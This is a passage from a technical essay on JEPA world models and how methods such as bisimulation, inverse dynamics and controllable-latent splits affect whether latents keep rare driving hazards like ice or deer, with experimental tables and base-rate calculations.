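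This does not help with an isolated coin toss, which contributes 0 bits, while a component whose forecast has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome contributes −1.20 bits. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so unless engineers set a minimum variance, it favors a motionless background that the predictor can copy exactly even more than squared error does.

### Rewards as a guide to relevance

Pendharkar's reward-grounded JEPA kept the random patch because it needed the patch to predict the reward. Bisimulation is a more general version of the idea. Two states are close under a bisimulation metric if they yield similar rewards and lead to similar next states. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, give the definition for an agent with a fixed policy π, a rule for choosing actions:

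$$d_\pi(z,z') = |r_\pi(z)-r_\pi(z')| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_\pi(\cdot\mid z),\,P_\pi(\cdot\mid z')\big)$$

Here r_π is the average immediate reward under the policy, P_π is the distribution of the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W₁ measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

In Pendharkar's images, the next bit is random regardless of what the patch shows now, so the W₁ term is zero and only the rewards can separate the two states. Pendharkar calculates a distance of 1 between them. In a single training run, the JEPA's latents separated the two values of the bit by only 0.105, compared with about 2.0 for the reconstruction and supervised models.

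The distance of 1 is correct when one compares the same action in both states. But the definition above first averages over the policy's actions, and this can hide the difference:

| Policy | Average reward, bit is 0 | Average reward, bit is 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the correct action | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance between the two states is zero under the policy in the last row, but an agent whose latent merges them can't follow that policy. To protect the features that distinguish such states, the metric has to compare states action by action.

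Toso and colleagues omit the reward term. JEPAs train without rewards, and a latent shaped by one task's rewards would be harder to reuse for another. Without that term, the metric separates states only if different things happen next. It would keep ice distinct from dry road, because the same steering leads to different positions on each, but it would merge the two values of Pendharkar's bit under any policy.

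The method did well at its goal of ignoring irrelevant changes. The baseline, DINO-WM, predicts features from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures and kept frozen here. Toso and colleagues' bisimulation model adds an encoder that compresses the 384 numbers for each image patch to 32. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, DINO-WM succeeded in 80% of trials and the bisimulation model in 78%. Across five altered versions of the scene, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5%, while the bisimulation model's rose by 3.1%. With 50 trials per condition, that rise is probably noise. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, the bisimulation model succeeded less often than DINO-WM in the original scene (36% against 48%), but it lost only 7.8% of its success in the altered scenes, while DINO-WM lost 47.6%.

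The method prevents collapse with a variance penalty like VICReg's, but it exempts the direction in which the latents vary most, because that direction mainly encodes the background in PointMaze. Hazards such as fog, smoke and floodwater also change much of an image at once, so this exemption might cause the encoder to lose them.

*Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) uses the agent's policy to determine what is relevant, so that the world model concentrates on what the policy uses. The experiments used two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a hopper that has to stand, and some put video from a "driving car" collection in the background. Cars are noise to the cheetah but would be essential to a driver, so the image alone can't determine what is relevant. Relying on the policy is also circular, because a policy that has never had to respond to a hazard doesn't depend on it, and so the method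 doesn't direct the world model to represent it.

### Actions favour what the agent controls

Recorded actions are easier to obtain than reward labels because a robot's log already contains them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses inverse dynamics alone to prevent collapse, which works because a collapsed latent contains no information about the action.

The team tested the method on scenes of coloured dots and counted the directions in which the latents varied appreciably. The count matched the number of independent movements the agent controlled. It was four for two dots controlled separately and two for a pair that moved together. It was also two when the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, so the encoder had ignored the random dot. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it, and the triangle turned at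 random. Pictures decoded from the latent showed a blob averaged over all orientations. Similarly, when a car spins on ice, the driver doesn't control its heading but urgently needs to know it.

Objects that the agent moves only by touching them fall in between. On Push-T, a nonlinear probe explained 88% of the variance in the block's orientation with inverse dynamics and 99% with SIGReg. Even so, inverse dynamics roughly matched SIGReg at planning on three tasks, and on a fourth, in which a robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded in 84% of trials against SIGReg's 59%. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that the latent may lack information that later tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug", but it would clearly be a flaw if the missing information were about an oncoming vehicle.

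*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on inferred actions, but trains in two stages. In the first, a small network infers the agent's actions from the present latent and the change that follows. In the second, the model receives the present image with slight noise added and learns to predict the same future latent as it would from the clean image. The encoder could meet this objective by discarding information until the noisy and clean latents agree, but then the small network could no longer infer the actions. Its weights stay fixed during this stage, so it can't adapt to a poorer latent.

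On Push-T, with stronger noise than in training, the success rate was 81.5%, compared with 15.3% for LeWorldModel. But the inferred actions preserve only information about the agent's own movements. Engineers who train a latent to ignore some visual change therefore need to be sure that the change never indicates a hazard. That is a fair assumption for faint pixel noise, but not for haze or a sudden loss of light.

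*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the latent's 192 numbers into a controllable part of 128, from which a network must be able to infer the action, and an uncontrollable part of 64, from which it must not. Each part has its own predictor. The separate uncontrollable part might help preserve hazards, but the planner measures its distance to the goal only in the controllable part. The design also assumes that the controllable part of the world changes only in response to its own present state and the agent's action, while everything else follows a separate rule. Under that assumption, a deer could never stop a car. Byrd and colleagues note that the method can't handle things that interfere directly with the task, as hazards do. The uncontrollable part also trains on the ordinary prediction loss, so representing an isolated random hazard still increases that loss.

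The team added coloured rectangles to the images as distractors and compared three models. The table gives success rates.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWorldModel, two distractors | Inverse dynamics, two distractors | CF-JEPA, two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
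| TwoRoom | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With two distractors, separating the latent made a large difference only on Reacher. With more distractors, its advantage over plain inverse dynamics grew on two other tasks, to 0.57 against 0.27 on Push-T and 0.82 against 0.46 on TwoRoom. But the model with the separated latent had a lower success rate than LeWorldModel on clean Reacher and Push-T, although this comparison is approximate because the clean LeWorldModel figures come from its original paper. The rectangles used as distractors never mattered to the task, so the experiment didn't test distractors that do.

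### Steering one feature through another

Sometimes engineers can't label a hazard but can measure something related to it. Levy and colleagues tested whether training on one feature can strengthen another. They reused the scene with two competing pairs of photographs, A and B and C and D, in which C could be copied into D's position in the next frame. They added a loss for reconstructing a coarse, 4-by-4-pixel version of C.

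At the largest weight, probes detected D almost as accurately as C, although the loss did not target D, and A and B became less well represented. This held at every copying probability from C to D that the team tested. The result is promising but needs repeating, because each setting had only one training run, the effect did not grow steadily with the weight, and the latent already represented C and D better than A and B when copying was frequent.

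In a second experiment, they gave C directly to the predictor through a small extra encoder. The representation of D improved when the probability of copying C was at least 0.75, but worsened when it was 0.60. The representation of A improved throughout, while B's mostly worsened. The theory can't explain this difference between A and B, because it assigns a value only to the pair.

The theory does give a measure of how much a set of features gains when the predictor receives extra information U. The sum of aleatoric uncertainty and leakage falls by I(U; Y′ | Y), which is the information U adds about the set's next values once its present values are known. In the earlier example of a light, a cyclist and two flags, this gives an awkward result when the predictor receives the light's colour.

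| Features kept | Sum without the extra input (bits) | Sum with the extra input (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Cyclist and one flag | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| Light and one flag | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the extra input, the encoder keeps the light and the cyclist. Once the predictor receives that input, it no longer needs the latent to supply the light's colour, so the encoder drops the light and keeps the cyclist and a flag. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, where C became less well represented at the highest copying probability. Feeding a smoke sensor's reading to the predictor could likewise cause the encoder to drop smoke from the latent, which is harmless only if the planner also receives the reading.

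An auxiliary loss avoids this danger because it requires the latent to contain the chosen feature. For icy roads, engineers might train the latent to predict wheel slip, which the car already records. Encoding ice should then help reduce the training loss, provided the training data contains enough icy roads. Whichever prediction target they choose, they would have to retest the other important features, as the losses for A and B show.

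### Keeping the detail

Reconstruction retained every patch in Pendharkar's experiment, relevant or not. But the patch covered 9 of 144 pixels, or 6% of the image, and was present in every image. A distant child who takes up 20 by 40 pixels of a high-definition frame covers 0.04%. If the child appears in one frame in 100,000, an average over all pixels and frames gives the child a weight of about 4 in a billion. A reconstruction term therefore gives much less assurance that a feature will be retained in a street scene than in a small synthetic image. Engineers can raise the weight on chosen objects, as Zhu and colleagues did with bounding boxes, but they must then again choose the objects beforehand.

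Freezing a pretrained image encoder is another way to retain detail. In DINO-WM, the prediction loss never changes the encoder, so it can't remove the traffic light from the latent, even if the light's next colour is unpredictable. However, DINO-WM's latent is more than ten times as large as that of Toso and colleagues' bisimulation model, and irrelevant changes disturb it. In their results on Push-T, moving distractors cut DINO-WM's success by 75%, compared with 17% for the bisimulation model.

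A hierarchy can keep detail at one level that it leaves out at another. Zhang and colleagues found that their lowest level kept the fast movements that the higher levels lost. However, this level trains on the same kind of loss as LeWorldModel, so training also favors dropping features that can't be predicted one step ahead. In planning, the lower level chooses actions by comparing its predictions with a subgoal from the level above, in the higher level's latent space. A detail that only the lowest level keeps can therefore change the predicted movement, but the planner can't penalize it directly.

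Engineers can also leave the latent unchanged and train a separate detector on the camera image. This detector doesn't depend on the world model's encoder, but when hazards are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a hazard appears in one frame in 100,000, and the detector catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of other frames. In 100,000 frames, it will produce about one correct alarm and 1,000 false ones. For half of its alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000. Uber's engineers faced a similar trade-off between avoiding false alarms and responding to real hazards when they added the one-second delay before hard braking.

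### When the hazard is almost never in the data

Every remedy that learns from examples is limited by how many it has. Each value of Pendharkar's bit appeared in about 200 of the 400 reward labels. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 steps, 400 randomly placed labels would include only 0.004 examples on average. Labelling all 20,000 transitions in that experiment would raise the average only to 0.2, so the problem is more a lack of data than a lack of labels. Collecting 200 examples at random would require labelling about 20 million steps, or about 560 hours of driving at ten frames a second.

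Engineers could deliberately collect 200 clips with the hazard and 200 without, which would require no more labels than Pendharkar used. Training on these clips would also change what the JEPA's loss rewards. A hazard that lasts for a whole clip but appears in only one clip in 100,000 carries about 0.0002 bits of predictive information. If it appears in half the clips, it carries 1 bit, so the latent is more likely to encode it. Balancing the clips doesn't help in this way with a hazard that flashes at random within each clip, which still needs a reward or some other signal.

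A model trained on such a balanced collection will overestimate the hazard's frequency, but engineers can correct for this. Suppose the model gives a scene a 90% chance of containing the hazard, which is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the true frequency of 1 in 100,000 gives a probability of about 0.009%. Even at that probability, the expected loss from driving on is 9, using the losses given earlier, so the planner should still brake.

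Finding the clips is the difficult part. A search based on latent surprise can miss hazards that the encoder has dropped. Searching the vehicle logs for sudden braking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the encoder. The clips may not need to come from the place where the model will be used. In the cyclone study described earlier, FourCastNet forecast one ocean's strong storms better when its training data still contained strong storms from other oceans. This result is encouraging, but FourCastNet isn't trained with a JEPA's loss.

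Engineers can simulate as many rare events as they want and label them exactly, because the simulator holds the true state. I don't know of any test of this with a JEPA and a rare hazard, but Toso and colleagues provide some indirect evidence.

Changing the backgrounds in 40% of DINO-WM's training data for PointMaze reduced its average loss of success in altered scenes from 21.5% to 7.8%. The loss was zero for the milder changes but still 22% for a strong colour gradient, which the altered training data did not cover. Simulated hazards may likewise protect a model much less against variations that engineers did not include than against those they did.

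Prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples a model needs. An engineer who knows that ice matters can write an auxiliary loss for it, or give BJEPA a prior that rules out sharp turns on an icy road. Both methods only cover hazards that somebody has listed. Pretrained image features depend less on such a list, because deer are common in photographs even though they are rare on roads. In PointMaze, the bisimulation model lost 29.4% of its success in altered scenes when its encoder was trained from scratch, but none when it used DINOv2's features. A frozen encoder might therefore represent a deer that never appeared in the driving data. The predictor would still have to learn how deer move, and a planner that only measures distance to a goal image would need a separate penalty for hitting one.
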